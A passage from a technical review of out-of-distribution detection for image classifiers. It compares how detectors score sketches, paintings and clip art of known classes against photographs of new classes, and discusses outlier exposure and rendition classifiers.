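| Detector | Catch rate, cropped | Catch rate, shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 23.0% | 23.7% |
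| Mahalanobis | 31.6% | 82.6% |
| Generalized ODIN | 75.0% | 93.8% |

The gap is large for the Mahalanobis detector, even allowing for what a crop leaves out. In this test, that detector added up distances from several layers. MaSF also uses early layers, so shrinking images might raise its catch rates in the same way.

Most of DomainNet's 345 classes are missing from CIFAR-10. DomainNet sketches could therefore differ from the training images of a network trained on CIFAR-10 in subject, style and sharpness at once, and a high catch rate would not show which difference the detector had picked up. A fair test would compare the sketches with DomainNet photographs of the same subjects, shrunk in the same way.

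The number of classes also matters. When Haroush and colleagues used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, the catch rate on house numbers fell from 99.0% to 89.7% for MaSF and from 75.8% to 41.9% for the Mahalanobis score. A detector that works with ten classes and tiny images may do much worse with 173 classes and larger images.

### Do detectors respond to style or to difficulty?

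Clip art usually has filled shapes and realistic colours, so classifiers may label it correctly more often than doodles. If so, detectors might be responding to how hard an image is to classify, and only indirectly to its style. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports both accuracy and detection for three styles, which allows a rough check.

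In one test, researchers trained a ResNet-50 on 300 object classes in five of DomainNet's six styles and tested how well detectors separated the sixth style from the other five. This task differs from separating drawings from photographs because the in-distribution images were not all photographs. In the clip-art test, they also included paintings, sketches, infographics and doodles, and only about a third were photographs if the test set kept DomainNet's proportions.

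The doodles were the easiest to detect and the hardest to classify, while clip art was the reverse. The averages in the table cover the ten detectors that work on an already trained classifier.

| Held-out style | Accuracy on the five training styles | Accuracy on the held-out style | Average AUROC | Softmax AUROC | Nearest-neighbour AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doodles | 69.4% | 14.5% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 88.0% |
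| Infographics | 73.9% | 21.9% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 82.7% |
| Clip art | 70.8% | 61.7% | 52.2% | 53.0% | 73.7% |

Three styles are too few to establish a rule, since three unrelated pairs of numbers would fall in exactly opposite order one time in six. A calculation gives a better idea of how much the classifier's errors could explain. Imagine a detector that gives every correctly classified image the same score and every misclassified image a lower one, regardless of style. If ties count as half, then

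AUROC = 0.5 + (accuracy on in-distribution images − accuracy on OOD images) / 2

This gives 0.5 + (0.694 − 0.145) / 2, or about 77%, for doodles, 76% for infographics and 55% for clip art. The softmax results are close to these, at 80.4%, 76.2% and 53.0%, so errors alone could account for most of what softmax detected. The match is partly luck, because softmax doesn't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

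Other detectors' scores follow the classifier's errors less closely. The nearest-neighbour score reached 73.7% on clip art, 19 points above the figure predicted from those errors, so the features must contain some information about style that doesn't show up as mistakes. ODIN scored 93.8% on doodles but only 63.7% on infographics, although the classifier misnamed most images of both kinds.

Photographs of new classes are a bigger problem for the idea that detectors respond to errors. A classifier gets every one of them wrong, so with the 73.6% accuracy of the classifier in Hsu's study, the formula predicts an AUROC of 86.8%, but softmax reached only 75.1%. Generalized ODIN caught fewer of these photographs than of the known-class sketches, even though the classifier had a chance of naming the sketches correctly.

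More plausibly, scores fall when an image lacks the features the classifier uses to recognise its classes. A photograph of a teapot has the shading, texture and solid shapes that activate many of those features. A doodle of a horse lacks most of them, while a clip-art horse may keep enough that the detector doesn't flag it.

### What the training labels change

Long and colleagues argue that a classifier becomes sensitive only to differences that separate its classes. They prove this for a simplified linear classifier whose classes form equally spread, bell-shaped clouds. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the class averages, the differences that matter are

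S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₃, …)

S is the set of all directions that can be built from differences between class averages. During training, the weights for every direction outside S shrink towards zero, so changes in those directions stop affecting the output.

They checked this with four artificial classes, each described by four numbers, that differed only in the first two. One group of OOD points was centred at (2, 2, −2, −2), far from the known class at (2, 2, 2, 2) but with the same first two numbers. Three detectors that rely on the classifier's output had AUROCs of 50.4% to 50.5% on these points, no better than guessing. When the team moved the centre to (0, 2, −2, −2), which also changes the first number, the AUROCs rose to 73.7% to 79.5%.

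Style doesn't help distinguish photographs of horses from photographs of bicycles, so on this account an object classifier doesn't need to represent it. Real drawings can still be detected because style and subject aren't fully separate. Leaving out a horse's coat in a drawing changes the style, but it also removes evidence that the animal is a horse.

The same study tested this on real images by changing only the labels. The team trained a second set of networks on the same five styles, but to name the style instead of the object. The ten detectors' average AUROC on clip art rose from 52.2% to 77.9%, and all ten improved. The clip art was the same, so a lack of visible differences can't explain its low scores with the object classifiers.

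Changing the labels didn't always help. ODIN's AUROC on infographics fell from 63.7% to 50.9%. On doodles, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC fell from 88.0% to 53.9% and varied widely between training runs. Long's team suggests that once the network had arranged its features by style, the doodles ended up close to one of the familiar styles. The style classifiers also detected new objects at about chance level, with AUROCs of about 50%.

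### Paintings, newer networks and classifiers trained on art

Long's team used paintings for training in all three experiments but never held them out. They suggest that their classifier performed well on clip art because its colour, shading and detail resemble those of photographs and paintings. By the same reasoning, realistic paintings might be about as hard to detect as clip art for a classifier trained only on photographs. This is a guess, and it would apply less to paintings that distort or flatten their subjects.

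In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) assembled a benchmark designed for variety, but none of its twelve datasets consists of paintings or sketches. The datasets cover five kinds of shift: new classes, deliberately manipulated images, synthetic images, corrupted photographs and photographs with several known objects. The synthetic images imitate ImageNet photographs, evidently well enough that existing detectors separated them poorly from real ones, with AUROCs between 53% and 66% on a ResNet-50.

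Results from the same benchmark suggest that the DomainNet figures may not apply to newer networks. Those figures all come from ResNets, a family of networks introduced in 2015. With the energy score, replacing a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, raised the benchmark's AUROC for new classes from 73.8% to 95.5%, but lowered it for corrupted photographs, such as blurred or noisy ones, from 91.1% to 83.8%. The same change could raise or lower the AUROC for drawings. A revised version of Long's paper tests a vision transformer, but only with ImageNet, so it doesn't show what would happen with DomainNet's styles.

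The reverse case, in which a classifier trained on art receives photographs, needs its own test. In *BOOST*, Vijendran, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on PACS and on KaoKore, a dataset of paintings, but they use "out-of-distribution" to mean "misclassified". Their tests therefore measure failure detection within a single dataset and don't show whether a classifier trained on paintings would flag a photograph.

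## Can a detector tell a drawing of a known object from a photograph of an unknown one?

Detectors usually can't. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues compared sketches of known classes with photographs of new ones, and all nine detectors they tested gave the photograph the higher score more often than not. Whether this is a failure depends on what a detector should flag, which researchers disagree about.

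### Should a detector flag a sketched dog?

Suppose a classifier that learned about dogs only from photographs receives a sketch of one. Hsu and colleagues counted such sketches as OOD in their DomainNet tests, so a detector was scored as correct when it flagged them. One argument for this choice is that high accuracy on photographs is no evidence of high accuracy on sketches, so a user who wants answers only under tested conditions has reason to reject every sketch. It also makes the detector's task easier, because the detector doesn't have to work out whether an odd image shows a familiar object in a new style or a new object.

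Full-spectrum detection instead requires the detector to accept the sketched dog and flag only new classes. Jingkang Yang, Kaiyang Zhou and Ziwei Liu proposed it in 2022. They argue that the main goal of machine learning is to generalise, so a model should cope with a change of style rather than detect it.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, gives two further reasons not to flag a known object in an unfamiliar style. A person sorting pictures into dogs and cars wouldn't call an oddly styled dog unknown. And since a classifier normally gives no answer for a flagged image, flagging restyled dogs wastes whatever ability it has to recognise them. The first reason fails if the person has been told to leave out drawings, as ImageNet's annotators were. The second is stronger, but how much it matters depends on how often the classifier would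 have been right.

In failure detection, the detector should flag the sketched dog only if the classifier gets it wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute this view to four groups of researchers, including Jaeger and colleagues (2023) and Guérin and colleagues (2023). These groups argue that safety requires protecting users from wrong answers, whatever the cause, so an evaluation shouldn't penalise a detector for rejecting a sketch that the classifier would have mislabelled. The drawback is that failure detection doesn't separate images of new classes from misclassified images of known ones. A system that collects examples of new classes to learn from would also receive misclassified photographs of dogs, which it can't use.

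Applying a formal definition of OOD still requires deciding whether the reference distribution is photographs of dogs or dogs in any medium. Zhang and colleagues call a distribution OOD if nearly all of it lies in regions where the reference distribution has almost no probability. If the reference consists only of photographs, sketches of dogs meet this definition, but their paper treats them as in-distribution because "dog" is a known class.

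### Choosing photographs that differ only in subject

A fair test of new-class detection needs photographs that differ from the training images only in subject. If they come from another source, a detector may respond to the source rather than the subject. Yang and colleagues took theirs from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, because the same procedure produced both.

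They removed the 1,000 known classes and all their subtypes and broader categories, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because ImageNet's category hierarchy is unreliable for them and doesn't, for example, place "cattle" under "herbivore". To avoid cases like the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles, they widened each known class to a more general category before deciding what counted as new.

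These steps left thousands of candidates. Comparing 5,074 of them with all 1,000 known classes would have meant more than 5 million checks, so the team looked only at candidates that share a direct parent with a known class, as "coffee maker" does with "microwave". This reduced the work to 13,831 pairs. The team dropped candidates that people can't reliably tell from a known class in a photograph, such as "viola", which looks like "violin". They also dropped candidates whose images show a known class, such as "Aqualung", since nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver.

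Twenty hours of selection and a 6-hour final review produced 31,807 images of 637 new classes, ranging from fried eggs to capacitors. The new classes include no living things, which limits what the results show because ImageNet's known classes include many animals. A photograph of an unknown animal might be harder to tell from a sketch of a known one.

### Known sketches against unknown photographs

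Yang and colleagues ran the detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and averaged the results. The table gives AUROC for eight of the nine detectors. In every column, the detector must flag the new-class photographs. In the first three columns, it must accept every image of a known class. In the last, it must accept only the sketches that the classifier labels correctly and flag the rest.

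| Detector | Accept photographs | Accept ImageNet-R | Accept sketches | Accept only correctly labelled sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% | 76.8% |
| Largest logit | 80.5% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 72.6% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 38.9% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| ASH | 79.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% | 70.4% |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% | 55.9% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% | 64.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 51.0% |
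| Nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 36.9% | 26.3% | 47.2% |

An AUROC below 50% means the detector usually ranks the two images in the wrong order. With the nearest-neighbour score, it ranks the photograph of the unknown object as more in-distribution than the sketch of the known one in nearly three out of four pairs.

Such a score contains information, but about the wrong thing. Reversing it would raise the nearest-neighbour AUROC on sketches to 73.7% but lower it on photographs of known classes from 59.3% to 40.7%, so this wouldn't fix the problem for a user who receives both.

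Softmax did best on sketches, though at 46.4% it was slightly worse than chance. The scores that compare an image's features with those of the training photographs did worst. Energy did about equally badly on sketches and ImageNet-R, but ViM, Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours did worse on sketches, possibly because ImageNet-R includes photographs of toys and sculptures, which keep more of the texture and shading of ordinary photographs.

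Yang and colleagues also measured how many correctly labelled images each detector rejected when its threshold was set to flag 75% of the new-class photographs. Softmax rejected 41.9% of the correctly labelled ImageNet-R images and 18.0% of the correctly labelled ordinary photographs. The corresponding figures were 61.2% and 19.3% for energy, 68.8% and 22.2% for ViM, and 83.1% and 57.8% for nearest neighbours. At this threshold, a ViM user would therefore lose more than two-thirds of the drawings and other renditions that the classifier labelled correctly.

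These results agree with the DomainNet tests, in which Generalized ODIN flagged sketches of known classes more often than photographs of new ones.

### Is it the style, or are drawings just further away?

Drawings may be less like ImageNet's photographs than the new-class images are. If so, a detector that flags the images furthest from its training data would be working correctly. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing images at similar distances from the training data.

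They measured each image's distance from its closest ImageNet photograph, using the features of a separate network trained on unlabelled photographs. They then split ImageNet-R and the new-class photographs each into 100 groups of images with similar distances, and calculated each group's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet photographs.

More distant groups were easier to detect. But at similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected ImageNet-R more easily than the new classes. The team fitted a straight line to each set of groups to separate the effect of distance from that of the dataset. For energy, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC at which the line started was about 85.0–87.4% for ImageNet-R and 75.5–77.9% for the new classes. The intervals did not overlap for ViM or ReAct either, but they did for softmax.

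Distance therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, at least for the newer detectors. This conclusion is limited by how distance is measured. A network trained on photographs may not capture every difference between a drawing and a photograph, so two images at the same measured distance need not be equally unusual.

In a smaller demonstration, the team zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. Before the zoom, softmax and three newer detectors (energy, ViM and ReAct) each scored it above 99% of the new-class photographs. After the zoom, the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, but the photograph scored above 95.3% of the new-class photographs with softmax, 83.7% with energy, 61.6% with ViM and 61.4% with ReAct. This is one image, and a zoom isn't a change of style, but it shows how far a score can fall when the subject and the classifier's answer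 stay the same.

The team also ran seven detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so every AUROC should be near 50%. This held for the new-class photographs, but blurred photographs tended to score as OOD, while noisy photographs and ImageNet-R images tended to score as in-distribution. Scores can therefore depend on the general appearance of an image even when the network has learned nothing.

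This bias can't by itself explain why detectors flag drawings, because in untrained networks it makes ImageNet-R look more in-distribution than ordinary photographs. The order reverses in trained networks, so training must produce an effect that outweighs the bias.

### Full-spectrum results from OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues tested more detectors than Yang's team, but they didn't test art separately. In their ImageNet test, a detector must accept 45,000 ordinary photographs, 10,000 photographs damaged by noise, blur and other corruptions, all of ImageNet-R, and ImageNetV2, a newer collection of ordinary photographs. It must flag images of new classes, which are split into a "near" group that is hard to detect and a "far" group that is easier.

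Adding the restyled, corrupted and newly collected images lowered most detectors' AUROC on the near group by more than 10 points. With a ResNet-50, softmax's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near group and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far group.

An AUROC of 60.8% still sounds better than guessing, but the ordinary photographs raise the average. The AUROC of a mixed set is the average of its parts, weighted by the number of images in each. With the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2, the additions come to 50,000, so their own AUROC, a, follows from

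60.8 = (45,000 × 76.0 + 50,000 × a) / 95,000

which gives about 47%. This is close to the 48.0% that Yang's team found for softmax on ImageNet-R, although the two studies used different networks and new-class images.

The smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%, was for MOS, which trains the classifier on a two-level hierarchy of classes. By the same calculation, its AUROC for the added images was about 60%. MOS was one of the weaker methods on ordinary photographs but one of the few that still tended to rank the added images in the right order.

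Varying the training photographs helped too. SHE is a detector that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. Its full-spectrum AUROC on the near group rose from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result on that group, when the classifier was trained with AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each photograph. Training on photographs that software had repainted in other styles helped less, at 66.6%, even though ImageNet-R supplies most of the added test images.

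The same tests also provide an argument against the full-spectrum rule. The ordinary classifier labelled 76.2% of the original photographs correctly but only 54.4% of the enlarged set, which works out to about 35% of the added images. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all the added images, and the classifier would then mislabel nearly two-thirds of them. Supporters of failure detection would say that the detector should have rejected the mislabelled images.

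### Evidence that the subject still matters

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that most detectors responded mainly to how unfamiliar the subject was, and much less to style. This seems to contradict *ImageNet-OOD*.

They argue that deciding which images are OOD is like deciding how many grains of sand make a heap. Since there is no sharp border, they measure how far an image has shifted in class and in style separately. They take an image's CLIP features f, multiply them by a matrix W and split the result in half:

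class part = first half of f · W

style part = second half of f · W

Training W on text alone makes it easy to vary class and style separately, as in the phrases "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a teapot". In the class part, training pulls the two dog phrases together and pushes the teapot phrase away. In the style part, it pulls the two photo phrases together and pushes the sketch phrase away. Because CLIP places matching texts and images near each other, the same matrix can then split an image's features into class and style parts.

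Long and colleagues divided ImageNet-21K into eight levels of class shift and eight of style shift, for 64 combinations, and tested detectors on a ResNet-50. An image's class shift is the distance from its class part to the closest class part in ImageNet-1K, and its style shift is the same distance for the style parts. Most detectors' AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest level of class shift to the highest. For softmax, AUROC rose by an average of 5.6 points with each level of class shift and fell by about 2.0 with each level of style shift, so unfamiliar styles made new classes slightly harder to detect.

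ImageNet-21K contains few strong styles, so Long and colleagues used an image generator to make images in styles such as "papercut". On these images, the effect of style reversed for many detectors, and a larger style shift made images easier to flag. They suggest that a moderate change of style obscures the features that reveal a new class, while a drastic change is itself a reason to flag the image.

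The two studies are therefore compatible. The subject matters most within the limited range of styles in ImageNet-21K, but sketches and paper cuts are well outside that range. However, the generated images are only a partial substitute for real art, because detectors also seemed to respond to the images being machine-made.

### Methods meant to keep class and style apart

One approach is to train the classifier to ignore style. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called SODIUM in *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains* and tested it on PACS. They trained on three of the dataset's four styles with one class left out, then tested whether a detector could find that class in the fourth style.

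SODIUM first splits each training image into a code for its content and a code for its style. Combining the content code of a horse with a random style code produces the same horse with a different look. Training then penalises the classifier for any difference between its features for the two versions:

penalty = average distance between g(x) and g(x′)

Here g gives the features, x is the original and x′ is the restyled version. SODIUM also blends the content codes of two classes, such as a horse and a guitar, to make images that belong to neither, and trains the classifier to give those images a low energy score.

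With the energy detector, SODIUM reached an average AUROC of 87.9% on PACS, compared with 80.1% for ordinary training. The penalty on style differences alone gave 80.9%, so almost all of the gain came from the blended images. The penalty helped much more with a detector that measures how densely the training features cluster around an image, raising its AUROC from 55.6% to 73.0%. Adding the blended images raised it further, to 85.7%.

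These tests used real drawings and paintings, but the known and new images in each test all came from the same unfamiliar style, so the results don't show whether a detector can tell a drawing of a known object from a photograph of an unknown one. A detector could score every sketch below every photograph and still get a perfect result, as long as it scored sketches of known classes above sketches of new ones.

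*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024; presented at a 2025 conference) introduces SONA, a method for changing the subject of a training photograph while keeping the rest. SONA adds noise to the photograph and uses a diffusion model to remove it. As the noise is removed, SONA steers the parts of the image that matter most to the original label, such as "barn", towards a new one, such as "airliner", and tries to preserve the parts that matter least. The classifier is then trained to spread its probability evenly over all classes for the altered image, so it learns not to treat a familiar setting as evidence of a known class.

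Yoon and colleagues report an AUROC of about 88% on new classes that resemble the known ones, roughly 6 points above earlier methods. That figure measures how well SONA separates similar subjects, not how well it works on art. SONA also trains a classifier only to recognize that a familiar-looking image can show something new, which doesn't help with a drawing that shows a known object in an unfamiliar style.

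A third approach adjusts the detector while it is in use. DART, from Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, works on images that arrive in batches. It keeps two running averages of the features, one for images that seem known and one for images that seem new. If an image's features are at distance d_known from the first and d_new from the second, its score is

score = 1 − d_known / (d_known + d_new)

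An image at distances of 2 and 6 scores 0.75, and one at distances of 6 and 2 scores 0.25. DART sorts each batch by this score and uses the result to update both averages, so they can follow a change in conditions such as fog. It also combines scores from several layers, because different kinds of damage affect different layers.

In their main tests, Lee and colleagues applied the same 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and weather effects, to both known and new images, but they included no art. On ImageNet, DART had an average AUROC of 89.1% and a catch rate of 80.8%, while the next best detector, ODIN, had 80.0% and 40.7%. ViM's AUROC fell from 87.6% on undamaged images to 30.3%, so a detector can rank known images as newer than new ones under noise and blur, as well as with sketches.

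It's unclear how DART would handle a batch that mixes photographs with drawings. The largest difference in such a batch might be between the styles, in which case the two averages could come to represent "photograph" and "drawing" instead of "known" and "new". DART reached an AUROC of 93.9% on batches that mixed undamaged and noisy images, but a noisy photograph still has a photograph's shading and colour. Most tests also used batches with equal numbers of known and new images, which few real collections would have.

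### Why one score can't serve all three views

Three images show the conflict: a photograph of a horse that the classifier wrongly labels "donkey", a sketch of a horse that it labels correctly, and a photograph of a teapot.

| Image | Flag every departure from the training data | Full-spectrum detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse, labelled "donkey" | accept | accept | flag |
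| Sketch of a horse, labelled "horse" | flag | accept | accept |
| Photograph of a teapot | flag | flag | flag |

A detector must score the horse photograph above the sketch to flag every departure from the training data, but it must do the reverse to detect failures. No single score can do both, and choosing a different threshold doesn't help because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

The same score can work for the first two views, at least for these images. If the horse photograph scores highest, the sketch second and the teapot lowest, a high threshold flags both the sketch and the teapot, and a lower one flags only the teapot, which is the new class. But existing detectors tend to score the teapot above the sketch, so any threshold that flags the teapot also flags the sketch.

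The conflict also appears with ordinary photographs. In *ImageNet-OOD*, using the largest logit instead of softmax raised the AUROC for new-class detection from 79.8% to 80.5%, but lowered it for failure detection from 86.9% to 84.1%. Yang and colleagues traced both changes to photographs of known classes that the classifier gets wrong. The largest logit ranks these photographs higher than softmax does, which helps new-class detection but hurts failure detection. It separated them better from new-class photographs (61.8%, against 54.7% for softmax) but worse from photographs that the classifier gets right (77.7%, against 86.4%).

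### What two scores would do

A detector could instead compute one score for style and another for class, which together would separate the four kinds of image if both worked perfectly. According to Yang and colleagues, Tian and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of shift in 2021. The class and style distances of Long and colleagues would be another starting point, although that paper uses them to sort test images rather than as a detector.

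| Image | Style score | Class score | What the pair indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse | high | high | known class in a familiar style |
| Sketch of a horse | low | high | known class in a new style |
| Photograph of a teapot | high | low | new class in a familiar style |
| Sketch of a teapot | low | low | new class in a new style |

The user could then choose a rule to suit the purpose, without needing a new detector for each one. Flagging images with a low class score gives full-spectrum detection, and flagging images when either score is low catches every departure from the training data. A rule based on the style score alone flags drawings regardless of what they show, which suits a collection limited to photographs.

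The class score is difficult to get right because it has to stay high for a sketched horse. If ViM were used for the class score, many horse sketches would score low on both style and class, and the detector would treat them like sketches of teapots. The style score is probably easier to obtain, since some networks can learn to classify an image's style directly.

Even with perfect style and class scores, failure detection needs a third score that estimates whether the classifier's label is right. If the classifier labels one horse sketch "horse" and another "zebra", both sketches have a low style score and a high class score, because both show a known class in a new style. In the *ImageNet-OOD* tests, softmax was the best of the nine detectors at telling right labels from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 76.8% when the known images were sketches.

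## Does it help if the model has already seen paintings and sketches?

Training on paintings and sketches helps a great deal if people have labelled them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a classifier on web images that they had sorted by hand. At its ordinary setting, it accepted 99% of ImageNet's photographs and flagged 92% of DomainNet's paintings and 98% of its sketches. Drawings are less useful when they serve only as examples of what a classifier should be unsure about, because a classifier trained to be unsure about sketches may not be unsure about cartoons. A model that has seen drawings among hundreds of millions of web images gets better at naming their subjects, which tends to make the drawings harder to flag.

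### Drawings as sample outliers

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on two collections at once. On ordinary labelled images it learns to name the class, and on a set of outliers it learns to spread its probability evenly over all the classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the loss as

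loss = E_in[CE(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[CE(f(x′), u)]

The first term is the usual training loss, averaged over in-distribution images x with labels y. The second is an average over outliers x′, where u stands for equal probabilities on all K classes, and α sets how much the outliers count. For an outlier, the cross-entropy works out to

CE(f(x′), u) = −(1/K) Σ_i log p_i

The sketch with logits of (4, 2, 1) for horse, donkey and bicycle has probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, which give a penalty of 1.84. The penalty is lowest, at log 3 or 1.10, when every class gets one third. Training therefore pushes the three logits together, and once the top probability is close to one third, almost any threshold will flag the sketch. The outliers need no class labels, so a folder of assorted drawings would be enough.

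The method also works without a classifier. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives a general form in which the second term can be any penalty that suits the model. Hendrycks and colleagues used this to make generative models less likely to assign images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs they were trained on. Generative models probably make the same mistake with plain sketches, so outlier exposure might help there too.

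If the outliers include sketches of horses, the loss trains the classifier not to recognise sketched horses. That suits a collection limited to photographs, but it is a drawback if drawings of known classes should be accepted.

Some of this damage occurs even when the outliers are photographs. Li and colleagues trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outliers from TIN-597, a set of small photographs. Exposure to the outliers improved detection of most kinds of new class, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on covariate-shifted images of known classes and also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. It did not improve detection of handwritten digits, probably because digits differ so much from photographs. It may also fail to help with line drawings, which likewise consist of strokes on an empty background.

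### Does the lesson carry over to other styles?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that training a detector on outliers lets it recognise kinds of anomalies it has never seen. Their outliers came from a very broad source. Their code repository, *outlier exposure*, lists 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of web pictures, and a cleaned subset of 300,000 for people who would rather not use the full collection. Someone who wants to detect art might instead pick a convenient narrow set, such as ImageNet-Sketch.

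With a narrow set of outliers, the network can learn the wrong rule. Suppose all the outliers are pencil sketches. The network can reduce the penalty by lowering its confidence whenever it detects thin dark lines on white paper, but this rule would miss an oil painting. It could also lower its confidence whenever photographic texture is missing, which would catch cartoons and many paintings as well. Both rules fit the training data, and the loss does not favour the second.

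The experiments below suggest that similarity between the outliers and the test images matters a lot, although none of them trained a model on one art style and tested it on another.

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compared three sets of outliers for training, and tested on Tiny ImageNet. Artificial near-misses of the known classes helped most, followed by CIFAR-100, then images of house numbers. All three beat training without outliers, so even poorly matched outliers were of some use, at least when the test images were photographs.

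Li and colleagues tried a related method, in which outliers form an extra class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers. By analogy, if the examples of "anything else" were pencil sketches, a network might classify a realistic painting of a horse as a horse, because it looks more like a photograph of a horse than like a pencil sketch.

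The same team found a reason for this, which is that different kinds of OOD images stand out in different features, so tuning a detector to one kind can make it miss another. They picked the feature directions that best separated ImageNet photographs from one OOD collection and computed the Mahalanobis score from those directions alone. When they chose the directions for the collection being tested, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for the photographs in *ImageNet-OOD* made the score worse on textures and on plants and animals.

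Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, doubt that any collected set of outliers can cover the whole border between familiar and unfamiliar images. Their method changes the given outliers during training to produce new ones beyond the originals. This could in principle extend a set of sketches towards other styles, but the changes target the classifier's weaknesses and may not resemble any art that people make.

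There is also some reason to think that training on drawings could help. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that when the outliers come from a different dataset, detectors tend to overfit the covariate shift between the two datasets instead of learning what separates known classes from new ones. This is a fault in a detector meant to find new classes, but useful in one meant to find drawings, where covariate shift is the target. Drawings are also less varied than "everything that isn't on the class list", so a training sample with a few thousand examples of each common medium might cover most of what a user will meet. That is a reasonable bet, but I know of no test that supports it.

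### Photographs and renditions as labelled classes

The more direct approach is to train a classifier whose classes are styles, instead of using scores. It detects renditions whether or not people could name their subjects, so its rejections match human refusals only when the instructions exclude depictions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed such a classifier to sort LAION-200M, a collection of about 200 million captioned web images with near-duplicates removed. They used their texture-based labels of natural, rendition and ambiguous. One annotator labelled the 19,000 web images at 750 to 1,000 an hour, or about 19 to 25 hours in total, and then went over them again. The other 12,000 labelled images came in equal numbers from twelve test sets.

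Their handbook covers many cases that the texture rule alone doesn't settle. A realistic book cover counts as natural, and a stylised one counts as a rendition. A tattoo is ambiguous if much of the hand or back is visible, and so is a sculpture with real objects around it. A blurry or grainy photograph stays natural as long as its texture survives. About a quarter of the web images (4,754 of 19,000) ended up in the ambiguous group.

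The team trained its classifiers on 13,000 of the web images and kept two balanced sets of 3,000 for validation and testing. All the classifiers started from a large version of CLIP already trained on about two billion captioned images, and two of them did best.

One is a fine-tuned CLIP with a new final layer that chooses among the three labels. The other uses density ratios, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. It trains a network to tell a reference group of images from a shifted group and estimates how much more likely an image is under the first than under the second:

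r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_shifted(x)

If the two groups are equally large and the network gives a probability of q that the image belongs to the reference group, then r = q / (1 − q). Cohen-Wang and colleagues set the threshold at r = 0.2, which corresponds to q = 1/6. Mayilvahanan's team trained one such classifier to separate renditions from everything else, which took about two hours on one high-end graphics processor.

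The table gives the share of renditions each classifier found at its ordinary setting and at the strict setting the team used to build its datasets.

| Renditions from | Density ratios, ordinary | Density ratios, strict | Fine-tuned CLIP, ordinary | Fine-tuned CLIP, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 93% | 60% | 75% | 38% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 98% | 71% | 91% | 57% |
| DomainNet sketches | 98% | 74% | 90% | 61% |
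| DomainNet doodles | 96% | 33% | 95% | 68% |
| DomainNet clip art | 93% | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| DomainNet paintings | 92% | 60% | 73% | 21% |
| DomainNet infographics | 88% | 39% | 74% | 30% |

At the ordinary setting, the density-ratio classifier accepted 97% of DomainNet's photographs and detected 98% of its sketches. The best OOD score in the earlier DomainNet tests accepted 95% of photographs but detected 37.5% of sketches of known classes. Given 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 10 DomainNet paintings, the classifier would reject about 10 photographs and detect about 9 paintings.

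Labels probably don't explain the whole gap, because the classifier also starts from a far larger network with far more training. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run an ordinary OOD score on the same version of CLIP.

Paintings were harder to detect than sketches for both classifiers, and at the strict setting the fine-tuned one detected only a fifth of the paintings. This fits the earlier guess that realistic paintings are hard for OOD scores to detect, as clip art is. Labels seem to reduce this difficulty but not remove it.

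The labels are somewhat uncertain. A rough CLIP-based classifier suggested a label for each image before the annotator saw it, which could have biased the human labels towards CLIP's own classifications. Two further annotators therefore relabelled the 3,000 test images. The majority agreed with the original label on 93% of them, and the strict classifiers did about as well on the revised labels as on the original ones. All the annotators were members of the team, so the agreement shows that people who know the handbook apply it consistently, but people outside the team might label some images differently.

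### What 98% precision costs

To build clean datasets, Mayilvahanan and colleagues set each threshold for 98% precision, meaning that 98% of the validation images given a label were labeled correctly. These thresholds lead to low recall, which is the share of all images of a kind that the classifier finds.

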